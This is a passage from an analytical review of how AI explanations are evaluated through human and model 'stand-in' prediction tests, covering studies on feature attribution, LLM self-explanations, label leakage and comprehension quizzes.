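Hase and Bansal tested 32 trained undergraduates, some of them twice, and collected 2,166 predictions. One model classified sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000. They compared LIME with four other methods:

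- Anchor gives a rule that nearly guarantees the same output whenever it applies.
- A prototype method shows the most similar known case.
- A decision-boundary method shows, edit by edit, how to reach an input with the opposite output.
- A composite combines LIME with these three.

On the census data, LIME raised accuracy by 11.3 points from an average baseline of about 71% (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 20 points). On film reviews, the five methods' estimated effects ranged from −1.9 to +3.8 points, and none was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by type of test, the prototype method improved counterfactual simulation by 9.5 points, but no method clearly improved forward simulation.

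The two positive results need caution because the two groupings give 20 comparisons on overlapping data, and at the usual 5% threshold about one in 20 would look significant even if no explanation had any effect. The study was also too small to rule out useful gains, since the margins of error were around 8 to 13 points. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict whether they would get the next answer right, though the study may also have been too small to detect a modest relationship.

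Colin and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 1,150 people and six methods that produce heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that mattered to the model. They assigned each person to one condition. Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images, and could look back at the training images during the test. One group saw no heatmaps. Another saw maps of whatever stands out to the eye, regardless of the model, to check whether any coloured picture would make people pay more attention.

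The score is accuracy with explanations divided by accuracy without them, so 1 means no benefit. The first model distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow. With the best heatmaps, people predicted its outputs about 82% of the time over the three rounds, against 62% without heatmaps, a score of 1.34. The second model sorted leaves into two botanical families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape, and the best method scored 1.13 (about 85% against 75%). The third model often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and no method did better than its 60% baseline. The irrelevant maps scored between 0.94 and 1.02, so extra attention does not explain the gains.

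The ratio makes scores hard to compare across tasks. With a baseline of 75%, even perfect prediction would score only 1.33, so the leaf heatmaps could not have matched the 1.34 for huskies and wolves. Methods can still be compared within a task, and their rankings changed from one task to the next. Saliency was among the weakest methods on huskies and wolves but the best on leaves.

Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on foxes because they show which part of an image influenced the model's decision, but not which feature of that part mattered. A heatmap that highlights snow is easy to interpret. One that highlights an ear is much less informative when both kinds of fox have ears and differ only in some detail of the shape. They also found that heatmaps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike, which supports this explanation. It is plausible,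 but with only three tasks it remains a hypothesis. They also compared their scores with a standard computed measure of faithfulness and found that it was a poor guide to which heatmaps helped people.

In a study of hotel reviews with 173 people, Arora and colleagues showed that a prediction test can miss something people have learned. Besides the linear model, they explained a classifier built on BERT, an early language model from Google. One group saw highlights from a simpler model trained to imitate the classifier, along with the 20 words most strongly associated with each class. The group then reversed the classifier's output on 31.6% of later reviews without this help, compared with 12.4% for people who had seen no explanations. But the group was no better at predicting the outputs (55.7% against 57.1%).

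Arora and colleagues' reason is that predicting the model's output requires people to weigh everything in a review together, whereas editing requires only a few words that push the output one way. LIME and integrated gradients, another highlighting method, helped with neither task once the highlights were gone. The linear model's smaller benefit in the editing test, 3 points of confidence, is uncertain because the paper's text reports it as statistically significant at the 5% level, but its results table reports significance only at the 10% level.

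### Easier to predict, harder to correct

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, asked whether people who can predict a model also use it better. Over four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that adds up weighted features. The model used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and people saw its output either with or without the weights. The two-feature and eight-feature models gave the same rounded prediction for each apartment, so any differences in behavior between the groups could come only from how the model was presented.

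In the first experiment, 1,250 people trained on ten apartments and then judged twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Since prices are numbers, the researchers measured how far each guess was from the model's prediction instead of counting correct answers. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them far too high.

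As expected, people were best at predicting the model when it used two features and its weights were visible. But on ordinary apartments, they followed this version no more closely than the others, even though following it would have made their estimates more accurate. On the two odd apartments, people who could see the weights were less likely to correct the model's mistake than people who could not.

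Two later experiments fit the researchers' suggestion that the display of weights distracted people from the apartment itself. In one, the difference almost disappeared when some participants got a note saying that the apartment was unusual. In the other, people gave their own estimate before they saw the model, and those who could see the weights then corrected its errors better than in the earlier experiments. A bank that tested only prediction would have chosen the transparent two-feature model, and its loan officers might then have missed more of the model's serious mistakes.

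### Explanations that language models write for their own answers

The reason a language model gives for its answer often implies how it should answer related questions. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, describe a case in which GPT-4 said it was hard to get a BLT in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect GPT-4 also to say that pork belly is hard to find there, but it said the opposite.

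Chen and colleagues tested this on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. Language models wrote ten related questions for each explanation. Three annotators then judged whether the original question, answer and explanation implied an answer to each related question. They could use common knowledge to fill gaps, and if nothing followed, they set the question aside. Precision is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave the implied answer:

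precision = (questions where the model gave the implied answer) / (questions where the explanation implied an answer)

An explanation can have high precision even if it only helps readers predict the model's answers to a narrow range of questions. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured generality, defined as one minus the average similarity between those questions. "Humans do not eat meat" applies to a wider range of questions than "Muslims do not eat pork".

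Average precision for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was about 80%. As a check, the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the measure can detect a bad explanation. But nobody predicted the answers without explanations, so the 80% does not show how much the explanations helped. People may have got some of the questions right anyway. The annotators could also set aside hard questions, and they judged only a little over half of the generated questions answerable.

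The study's most important result is that the plausibility of explanations had almost no correlation with their precision (0.012). Other people rated plausibility by judging how factually correct and coherent each explanation was. These raters agreed with one another far more (0.388), so noisy ratings can't be the whole reason for the low correlation. Training a model to write explanations that people approve of may therefore do nothing to make the model more predictable.

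Both the models and the task are old by now. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Limpijankit and colleagues that applied the test to longer generated texts and found that explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones.

### Does the gain depend on how the question changes?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison and varied the changed questions. They took 50 yes-or-no questions that GPT-4 had answered and changed each in seven ways. Three language models each wrote a follow-up question, and the other four kinds came from deliberate edits:

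- Flipping a presupposition makes the question conditional on something untrue. "Did the king of France visit Berlin?" becomes a question about what a president would do if France had one instead of a king.
- Adding context puts a relevant fact into the question.
- Replacing a term might turn "car" into "sports car".
- Changing a quantifier might turn "all birds" into "some birds".

The participants were 28 student volunteers, most of whom used language models often. In the first phase, they saw the original question, GPT-4's answer and the follow-up. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5, guessed GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and wrote why. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation. The table gives their accuracy. Its second column shows how often each kind of change altered the model's answer across the full set of questions.

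| Kind of follow-up | Model's answer changed | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-3.5 | 50% | 56% | 54% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 53% | 46% | 47% |
| Written by Llama 3.3 | 52% | 58% | 58% |
| Presupposition flipped | 53% | 36% | 40% |
| Context added | 35% | 76% | 82% |
| Term replaced | 40% | 76% | 80% |
| Quantifier changed | 40% | 82% | 84% |
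| All | | 61.4% | 63.4% |

The kind of change affected accuracy much more than the explanation did. Baseline accuracy ranged from 36% to 82%, while the gain from explanations ranged from −2 to +6 points. People did best on the three kinds of change that least often altered the answer, where "the same answer as before" is a good guess. Hong and Roth even suggested this strategy for similar questions in their instructions. The gains are uncertain because there were only 50 questions of each kind, so 6 points is three questions. A researcher who had used only GPT-3.5's follow-ups might have concluded on weak evidence that explanations do slight harm, or, with only added context, that they help.

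The overall 2-point gain is just as uncertain. If each phase collected one guess for each of the 350 follow-ups, the gain is seven guesses. By a standard rule of thumb, reliably detecting a 2-point difference between two groups at this level of accuracy takes more than 9,000 independent guesses per group, and detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,500. Hong and Roth report no significance test for the human results.

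The fixed order of phases confounds the comparison. Everyone worked without explanations first, and no group went through both phases without them. The screenshots show the same question in both phases, so a second look could have improved some guesses, while tiredness could have made others worse. The paper mentions no feedback between phases, and a lack of feedback would have limited what people could learn about GPT-4 from practice alone. Still, the order could account for all of a gain this small, or it could hide a larger real effect. Using separate groups would have solved the problem, as would giving each person different questions in the two phases and having half the people start with explanations.

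The wording of the instructions may also have affected the results. One passage described the explanation as the model's reasoning about the follow-up question, when it was about the original question. The explanations ended with a sentence such as "So the answer is no", and some participants may have copied that answer to the follow-up question.

Confidence rose much more than accuracy, from 3.21 to 4.38 on the five-point scale. The order of phases may also explain part of this, but probably not all of it. Participants' comments on their guesses suggest that explanations helped when they stated a criterion that the follow-up also depended on. But one participant, after reading that a mail carrier's job compared in some way with more dangerous ones, inferred that the model would judge police officers to be in danger and changed a correct guess to a wrong one. Hong and Roth describe explanations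 like this one as persuasive without being diagnostic.

The paper's abstract states that explanations consistently improve accuracy for both people and language models acting as the reader, but the evidence for people is too weak to support "consistently". The language models gained far more, but Hong and Roth counted a language model's refusal to guess as an error and did not let people refuse, so the two sets of gains aren't comparable. Automated readers are attractive because studies with people are hard to scale, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* warns that these readers can predict without using the explanation.

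### Is prediction the right thing to test?

The main objection to all of these tests is that most people who receive an explanation never have to predict what the model will do. The loan officer can already see its recommendation on her screen, and Judith is only trying to get a loan.

The usual argument for prediction tests is that they measure understanding without anyone having to know the correct answers to the underlying task. A bank can't easily check whether a loan officer was right to refuse someone, because it never finds out whether that person would have repaid. But it can run the model on any application, real or invented, and compare the output with the officer's prediction of it. Colin and colleagues stress that they score predictions only against the model's outputs, so the test works even when the model is wrong. This matters for finding biases, where the reader has to learn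 a rule that the model should not be using.

The reply is good for the auditor. It also partly holds for Judith, provided the test uses counterfactual changes she could make. It is weakest for the loan officer, who could learn to predict perfectly that the model refuses everyone with an F and still not know which of them would have repaid.

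## Using trained models in place of human readers

Prediction tests with people are slow and expensive, so many evaluators use a trained model as a stand-in for the human reader. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested explanations in 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the reader, at a total cost of about $7. But a stand-in may pick up signals that people would never notice, and it may score well without using the explanation.

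### How a stand-in test works

The basic method uses two models. One makes decisions that come with explanations. The other stands in for the human reader and predicts those decisions with and without the explanations. The score is the difference in its accuracy.

Two papers from 2022 shaped this approach. Danish Pruthi and colleagues, in *Evaluating Explanations*, treated explanation as teaching. A student model learns to imitate a teacher model and sees the teacher's explanations during training but not during the test. The explanations are good if the student imitates the teacher better than it would have without them. Valerie Chen and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, built a simulation for each particular use by training a model on the information a person would receive and having it answer the question that person would face. At the bank, the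 auditor and the loan officer would face different questions.

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) trained models to stand in for human readers, using the same architecture as the model being explained. One stand-in learned from plain texts and the others from texts with explanations inserted. The researchers then compared how well each reproduced the original model's outputs. Explanations that linked pairs of phrases helped the most, outperforming highlighted single words.

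A stand-in trained in this way learns any pattern that connects the explanations to the outputs, including patterns no person would notice. A general-purpose language model needs no such training and reads more like a person does, but it can already do many of the tasks.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as stand-ins for human readers to test the explanations that other language models write for their own answers. In this test, called counterfactual simulation, the stand-in predicts a model's answer to a slightly changed question, with and without seeing the model's explanation of its original answer.

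A stand-in that is right 90% of the time without explanations can gain at most 10 percentage points, while one that is right 60% of the time can gain 40. Mayne and colleagues therefore divide the gain by the room for improvement and call the result Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG):

NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, NSG is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30% of the stand-in's errors. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative score means the explanations made predictions worse.

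NSG avoids the problem with Colin and colleagues' ratio, whose maximum depends on the baseline. But when the baseline is high, a few lucky guesses can change the NSG a lot, because a rise from 0.95 to 0.96 gives the same score (0.20) as a rise from 0.70 to 0.76. A score of 1 may also be impossible if the tested model answers the same question differently on different occasions. Mayne and colleagues estimate that this inconsistency limited Qwen3-32B to an NSG of 77.8%. It scored 35.6%, so inconsistency explains only part of the shortfall.

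The questions came from seven datasets, which covered heart disease, diabetes, breast cancer, staff turnover, income, bank marketing and moral dilemmas in which a vehicle must hit someone. Each dataset supplied 1,000 pairs of questions, and each question had two possible answers. In all but the moral dilemmas, the changed question was another record from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. For example, a question about one heart patient might be followed by a question about a similar patient in a different age group. Using real records avoids the odd or medically impossible cases that automatic editing can produce. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models and averaged the results over five stand-ins.

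| Model that wrote the explanations | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Explanations after which all five stand-ins were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

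Explanations from all 18 models helped on average, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or an NSG of 11.0% to 36.5%. Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored best, so larger or more capable models didn't reliably give the stand-ins more useful explanations.

Average NSG differed widely between subjects. It was 42.8% for diabetes but only 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where some models' explanations made their behavior harder to predict. Gemma 3 12B, for example, scored −30.4%. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a vehicle continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, saying that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men.

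Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five stand-ins made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases for the ten models whose rates they list. "Misleading" may be too strong for some of these cases, because a case counts even if all five stand-ins would have been wrong without the explanation. A stricter definition would count only cases where the explanation turned correct predictions into wrong ones.

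Reasoning traces were less useful than the explanations written for users. For the Qwen 3 family, where the researchers could compare the two, the traces were about five times as long but consistently gave a lower NSG. A bank that shows its auditor the whole trace may therefore make the auditor's job harder.

### Does the gain come from the model's knowledge of itself?

An explanation could help a stand-in just by describing a sensible way to think about the problem. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They used the three best models in each family and left out stand-ins related to the model that wrote the explanation.

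| Family of the tested model | NSG with its own explanations | NSG with other models' explanations | Share of the gain that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 91% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 92% |

The models' own explanations did better in every family, and none of the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. The evidence supports such an advantage, but it is small, since the differences of 1.7 to 4.3 points of NSG correspond to roughly half a point to one point of accuracy. Most of the gain remained when a model without access to the tested model's reasoning wrote the explanation.

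This matters for the paper's claim that NSG measures faithfulness. Another model's explanation might describe the tested model's criteria correctly, because the two models learned similar ones. But a high NSG can't show that an explanation came from the process that produced the answer. It is better evidence that the explanation is useful, at least to the stand-ins, and someone who only wants to predict the model may not care where the explanation came from.

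Part of the benefit came from reducing a simple error. Without explanations, the stand-ins too often predicted that the model would change its answer. When the answer stayed the same, the stand-in gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change 35.4% of the time without the explanation and 18.2% with it. The explanation may have shown which features mattered, or it may only have made the stand-in more likely to repeat the original answer. Comparing the stand-ins with a rule that always repeats the original answer would help separate these possibilities.

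The choice of stand-in also affects the score. The three weaker stand-ins gained 11 to 12 percentage points from explanations, while the two stronger ones, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, gained about 5. The difference remains after normalizing, with NSGs of about a third for the weaker group and just under a quarter for the stronger. Today's strongest models might gain even less. An NSG therefore measures how useful an explanation is only for the readers tested.

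### When an explanation gives away the answer

Label leakage affects stand-ins as well as people. *RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. A useful rationale states that he is a person and that people can ride horses. "The answer is True" gives no reason, but it helps a stand-in at least as much, as does "Chuck Norris could ride a horse", which combines the question and its answer into a statement. At the bank, "this applicant does not meet our standards" would let a stand-in predict every refusal without learning anything about the standards.

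Leakage-adjusted simulatability, which Peter Hase and colleagues proposed in 2020, is meant to limit the effect of rationales that give away the model's output. A stand-in model predicts the output from the rationale alone, and if it is correct, the rationale counts as leaking. The researcher then averages the accuracy gain for leaking rationales with the gain for non-leaking ones. If 80 of 100 rationales leak and raise accuracy by 25 points, while the other 20 raise it by 2 points, the ordinary average is 20.4 points, but the adjusted score is 13.5 because each group counts equally.

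The adjustment reduces the influence of leaks but doesn't remove it, and it fails if every rationale leaks, because one group is then empty. It may also misclassify good explanations. For example, "Debt above $50,000, which this model always refuses" would count as leaking because it reveals the output, even though it does so by giving the model's actual rule.

*REV*, the V-information measure for written rationales, counts only the information a rationale adds to a baseline sentence that restates the question and answer, so an empty rationale should score zero. Jiang and colleagues point out that the baseline sentence can itself reveal the answer. A good rationale then has almost no uncertainty left to remove, so it can score as badly as an empty one.

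Their own measure, RORA, tries to make the stand-in ignore the leak:

1. A small model predicts the answer from the rationale alone, and the researchers identify the words it relies on. A small model is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these words are probably giveaways.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer. "The answer is True" might become "The answer is False", while the facts about people and horses stay the same.
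3. The stand-in trains on all the versions under a penalty for relying on anything that predicts the answer in one version but not in the others.
4. The score is the improvement in the log probability the stand-in gives to the correct answer, compared with a model that never sees a rationale.

Jiang and colleagues tested the measures on yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning. The scales differ, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

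| Measure | Relevant facts | Facts plus the answer | Question and answer as a statement | The answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| RORA without its leakage controls | 0.121 | 0.673 | 0.505 | 0.673 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| Leakage-adjusted simulatability | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |

RORA is the only measure that gives factual rationales about the same score whether or not they include the answer, and ranks both well above empty rationales. The researchers who ran the comparison had a stake in the result because they have a competing measure, but the undefined scores follow from how leakage-adjusted simulatability works.

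RORA also ranked rationales from four language models in the same order as human raters did, but the version without leakage controls produced the same order, so this result gives little support for the controls. The controls may also penalize a word that predicts the answer because it names the real reason. If a credit model refuses most people with high debt, the small model may treat "debt" as a giveaway, and the stand-in may learn to ignore the most useful word in the explanation. And since RORA measures how well a rationale supports an answer, sound reasoning can get a high score even if the model that gave the answer never used it.

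### Highlights can leak too

Sun and colleagues let their stand-ins see highlights during the test on the grounds that highlights add no information to the text, but the choice of what to highlight can carry information. For example, a method could highlight "the" whenever the credit model refuses an applicant and "and" whenever it approves one. Neither word has anything to do with credit, but a trained stand-in would soon learn the code and predict every decision, while a human reader would probably be puzzled.

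*Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) warned that an explainer can signal a model's decision through its choice of features, even when the features themselves are uninformative. It therefore trains the evaluating model on randomly chosen subsets of the features. The evaluator learns what each subset reveals about the output, but not which of the explainer's choices go with which decisions, so an explainer gets no credit for using a word like "the" as a signal.

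This remedy can still rank explanations in the wrong order. A method that leaks the output through its choice of words can score higher than one that doesn't leak but highlights nothing useful, if the words it highlights are moderately informative. Aahlad Puli and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define the problem more exactly. An explanation encodes the output if the choice of features helps to predict the output beyond what the values of those features reveal. They add a penalty for this extra predictive power. The penalty relies on a model to estimate that power, so it will miss the encoding if the model is too weak to detect it.

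Mayne and colleagues' counterfactual test avoids the simplest form of leakage. The stand-in model receives the original answer in both conditions, and the explanation doesn't refer to the changed question. An explanation that repeats the original answer can still affect the model's prediction, but it can't directly reveal the answer to the changed question.

### Stand-ins that don't need the explanation

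*ConSim* used trained models as stand-ins for human readers to compare methods that explain a text classifier through concepts. These methods look for recurring patterns in the classifier's internal calculations and describe each in a few words. For example, a classifier that guesses occupations from short biographies might have a concept that responds to "teeth" and "dentistry". The stand-in got a description of the task and, depending on the setting, a list of the important concepts, examples of the classifier's outputs, or both. It then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts, without explanations for those texts.

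Non-negative matrix factorization, one method of finding concepts, ranked first overall, while two other methods ranked below giving no explanation. But when the model standing in for a human reader was given the real class names, such as "surgeon", the explanations made no clear difference. Poché and colleagues suspected that this model was classifying the texts itself without using the concepts, so they also ran the test with the names replaced by labels such as "Class_0". The explanations then clearly helped.

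Two members of the team, Antonin Poché and Fanny Jourdan, re-examined the method with new colleagues in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (September 2026). They broadly reproduced the original ranking with different classifiers and a different stand-in. They then tried four language models as stand-ins on six datasets and added highlights and written rationales to the comparison.

When the class names were visible, stand-ins scored above 0.7 on several datasets with only a description of the task and no explanations or examples of the classifier's outputs. The researchers had balanced correct and incorrect outputs, as Hase and Bansal did, so a stand-in that always gave the correct answer would score only 0.5. To score 0.7, a stand-in must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, even if it matches every correct output (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7). Balancing therefore doesn't prevent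 high scores without explanations when the stand-in and the classifier tend to make the same mistakes.

The same problem was clearer with film reviews, where the stand-in models usually agreed with the review's true sentiment but matched the classifier's outputs only 45% to 53% of the time. They were judging the reviews instead of predicting what the classifier would output. Explicitly telling them to imitate another classifier, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

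Explanations helped the three stronger stand-in models only a little. Concepts typically raised their scores by one to three points, and rationales did not reliably raise them. The fourth stand-in, Llama 3.1 8B, did worse with most kinds of explanation. In a set of biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the main concept for dentists with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another method described it with "scholarship" and "professor" and marked it as evidence against being a dentist. Both methods had the same average score, 0.712.

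Hiding the class names created a different shortcut. The researchers added a baseline that simply gave the name of the predicted class as its "concept". When the class names were visible, this baseline did no better than no explanation. When they were hidden, it scored 0.022 higher than the best real method and 0.138 higher than no explanation. The stand-in could learn from it that "Class_0" meant "surgeon", then go back to classifying the texts itself. Some of the real methods' scores may come from the same shortcut, since "teeth" and "dentistry" also reveal which class is which.

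These results don't prove that the stand-ins ignored the explanations, which may have contained little that a capable reader didn't already know. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, where prior knowledge helped less. The stand-ins also had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models might behave differently.

### How far this affects the NSG results

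Mayne and colleagues also used language models on familiar kinds of task, so their stand-ins could have used the same shortcut. A stand-in that answers the medical question itself would often match the tested model without any explanation. But it can do this whether or not it sees the explanation, so subtracting the baseline removes most of the effect on the score. If anything, a stand-in with this ability has less to gain from the explanation, which is consistent with the lower gains of the stronger stand-ins.

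The hidden-name problem doesn't arise either, because the answers in the NSG test have their ordinary meanings. The gains are larger, at 4 to 11 points, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because the stand-in in the NSG test reads about a case very similar to the one it has to predict, while the concept study tested whether explanations help with new texts in general. NSG fell when Mayne and colleagues used changed cases that differed in more features.

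So the re-examination only slightly weakens the finding that explanations helped these stand-ins on average. It is a stronger argument against using the accuracy figures by themselves, since an accuracy of 82% with explanations is a gain of only 9.5 percentage points over the 72.5% reached without them. Neither study shows whether a person would gain as much.

### Stand-ins that judge answers

Some stand-ins, more like the loan officer, see an answer and have to accept or reject it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 14 models that can read both text and images. Each model saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, but was not told the correct answer. The images included medical scans and charts. In the main set, 96 of the proposed answers were wrong and 84 were right. The researchers varied the explanation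 while keeping the answer the same.

| What accompanied the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| A plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The explanations mostly made the judges more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong. On average, their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones did not clearly change. The plain justifications had about as much effect as arguments written with 41 different persuasion techniques.

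Whether this looks like an improvement depends on how many of the answers are right. If half of them are, these rates give an accuracy of about 60% without an explanation and 59% with a plain justification. If 90% are right, the justification raises accuracy from 73% to 82%, because accepting more answers helps when most of them are right.

The controls suggest that the content of the explanation mattered. Generic text made the judges slightly more likely to reject answers, and an explanation taken from another question made them much more likely to. The judges evidently used the explanations, which is the opposite of the shortcut in the concept study, but they did not check them properly against the image. Even on easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves 93.2% of the time, persuasive arguments reduced the rejection of wrong answers from 84% to 77%.

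Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they had explanations. Luna also rejected fewer correct answers, so its judgment improved. On a separate set of images, however, it too became more willing to accept wrong answers. An instruction to decide cautiously helped on average, but the change in the share of wrong answers rejected ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 point for another.

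### Do stand-ins agree with people?

There is little direct evidence that trained models can stand in for human readers. Poché and colleagues cite a 2024 study by De Bona and colleagues, which found that conclusions drawn with language models as readers tended to correlate with those of human studies. But Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nothing proves people would rank the concept methods as GPT-4o-mini did. RORA agrees with human ratings of rationales, but high ratings often don't go with better predictions. Hong and Roth tested people and language models on the same kind of prediction, but the two groups had different rules about refusing to guess, so their gains are hard to compare.

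Stand-ins tend to agree with one another. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, three of the four made the same prediction about 85% of the time. The five stand-ins in the NSG study ranked the 18 models similarly, with an agreement score of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1. This agreement shows the results don't depend entirely on one stand-in. But language models are trained on much of the same text, so they may share knowledge and mistakes that people don't have.

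A negative result can be informative if the stand-in had to learn the task from the explanations. If the explanations don't help a well-trained stand-in with plenty of data, they probably won't help people either, unless people have background knowledge it lacks. A positive result is weaker evidence, because the stand-in may have relied on a code that people would miss or details they would forget. With a general-purpose language model, even a negative result is hard to interpret, because the model may have been able to do the task without help when a new loan officer would find it difficult.

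### Checks before trusting a stand-in

The checks below draw on the recommendations in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* and the controls in the other studies. They cost much less than a human trial.

- **Measure what the stand-in can do without help.** Run it with only the task description, then with examples but no explanations. In a counterfactual test, also score the rule "same answer as before". Explanations that can't beat these baselines have not shown any benefit.
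- **Use decisions that general knowledge can't predict.** Include plenty of the model's errors. The bank could also train a test model on an invented rule, such as refusing anyone who applies on a Tuesday, and check whether explanations help the stand-in discover it.
- **Swap the explanations.** Try generic text, an explanation from another applicant's file and one written by a different model for the same decision. If the generic text helps as much as the real explanation, the content isn't doing the work. If another model's explanation helps as much, the test has found no sign of self-knowledge.
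- **Include an explanation that only names the output.** If it wins, the test rewards leakage and its ranking of the other methods is unreliable.
- **Use several stand-ins and report each one.** They should include a strong model and should come from different families. An average can hide a stand-in for which the explanations did harm.
- **Separate right outputs from wrong ones.** This matters most when the stand-in accepts or rejects answers, since overall accuracy can rise while it catches fewer mistakes.
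- **Repeat part of the test with people.** It is enough to start with the method that ranked highest, one that ranked low and a group without explanations. To detect a rise from 70% to 79% reliably, a study needs roughly 375 independent guesses in each group. If people don't show the same pattern, the stand-in's ranking shouldn't decide which explanations the bank uses.

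## Measuring understanding, and the feeling of understanding

Someone can predict a model's outputs fairly well without knowing what it bases them on. An auditor who has noticed that the bank's model refuses most people with an F rating will guess many of its decisions correctly, but he has to report whether age affects them. Researchers can test this knowledge by asking him questions about the model or having him describe it. Many researchers only ask whether he feels he understands the model, which is quicker but doesn't measure what he knows about it.

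### Comprehension quizzes

*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review from the explainable AI program of DARPA, the US defense research agency, cites a proposal that a good explanation must enable people to answer questions about the system, especially counterfactual ones. A quiz puts this into practice. Suppose the bank's model uses credit rating, salary and loan size, and ignores age, postcode and the time of the application. The auditor has read bar charts that explain its decisions on Judith and several other applicants. Three items might read:

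1. **Used or ignored.** Which of these can change the model's decision: credit rating, salary, loan size, age, postcode, time of application? Tick all that apply.
2. **What if.** The model refused Judith, who has an F rating and earns $30,000. What would it have decided if she had earned $90,000 and nothing else had been different?
3. **What follows.** In the chart for Judith's refusal, the bar for her credit rating is longer than the bar for her salary. Which statement follows? (a) The model refuses everyone with an F. (b) It would have approved Judith with a C. (c) Her rating pushed her score further towards refusal than her salary did. (d) Judith would not have repaid the loan.

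For the list of features, a fair score is the share of used features that the auditor ticks minus the share of ignored features that he ticks. If he ticks credit rating, salary and postcode, he gets 2/3 − 1/3 = 0.33. Someone who ticks everything or nothing gets 0.

A single what-if question proves little, because a guess is right half the time. The researcher should ask several, with as many changes that alter the decision as changes that don't, and then correct for guessing:

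corrected score = (share correct − share expected from guessing) / (1 − share expected from guessing)

With two possible answers, 15 correct out of 20 gives (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.5. These questions are a small prediction test, but the researcher can write them to test for particular beliefs, such as the belief that a high salary makes up for an F.

The correct answer to the question about the chart is (c), but the wrong answers also show what an auditor misunderstood. An auditor who picks (a) has turned a reason for one refusal into a general rule, and one who picks (d) has confused the model's reasons with facts about Judith. It is therefore better to report scores for the three kinds of question separately than to add them up.

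The correct answers about features and salaries have to come from running the model, not from the explanation. Otherwise the quiz tests only whether people remember what they read, and every reader could get full marks after reading an explanation that wrongly attributes a decision to low ratings. A second group should take the quiz without seeing any explanations, since people can guess that a credit model uses credit ratings.

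### Describing, drawing and teaching back

A quiz can reveal only the beliefs that its writer thought to ask about. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists more open-ended ways to find out a user's mental model (their picture of how the system works). Participants can draw a diagram of the system, look for planted errors in a description of it, or explain it in their own words, which researchers call teach-back. If the auditor tells a new colleague that the model marks people down for applying late at night, he reveals a belief that few quizzes would have asked about.

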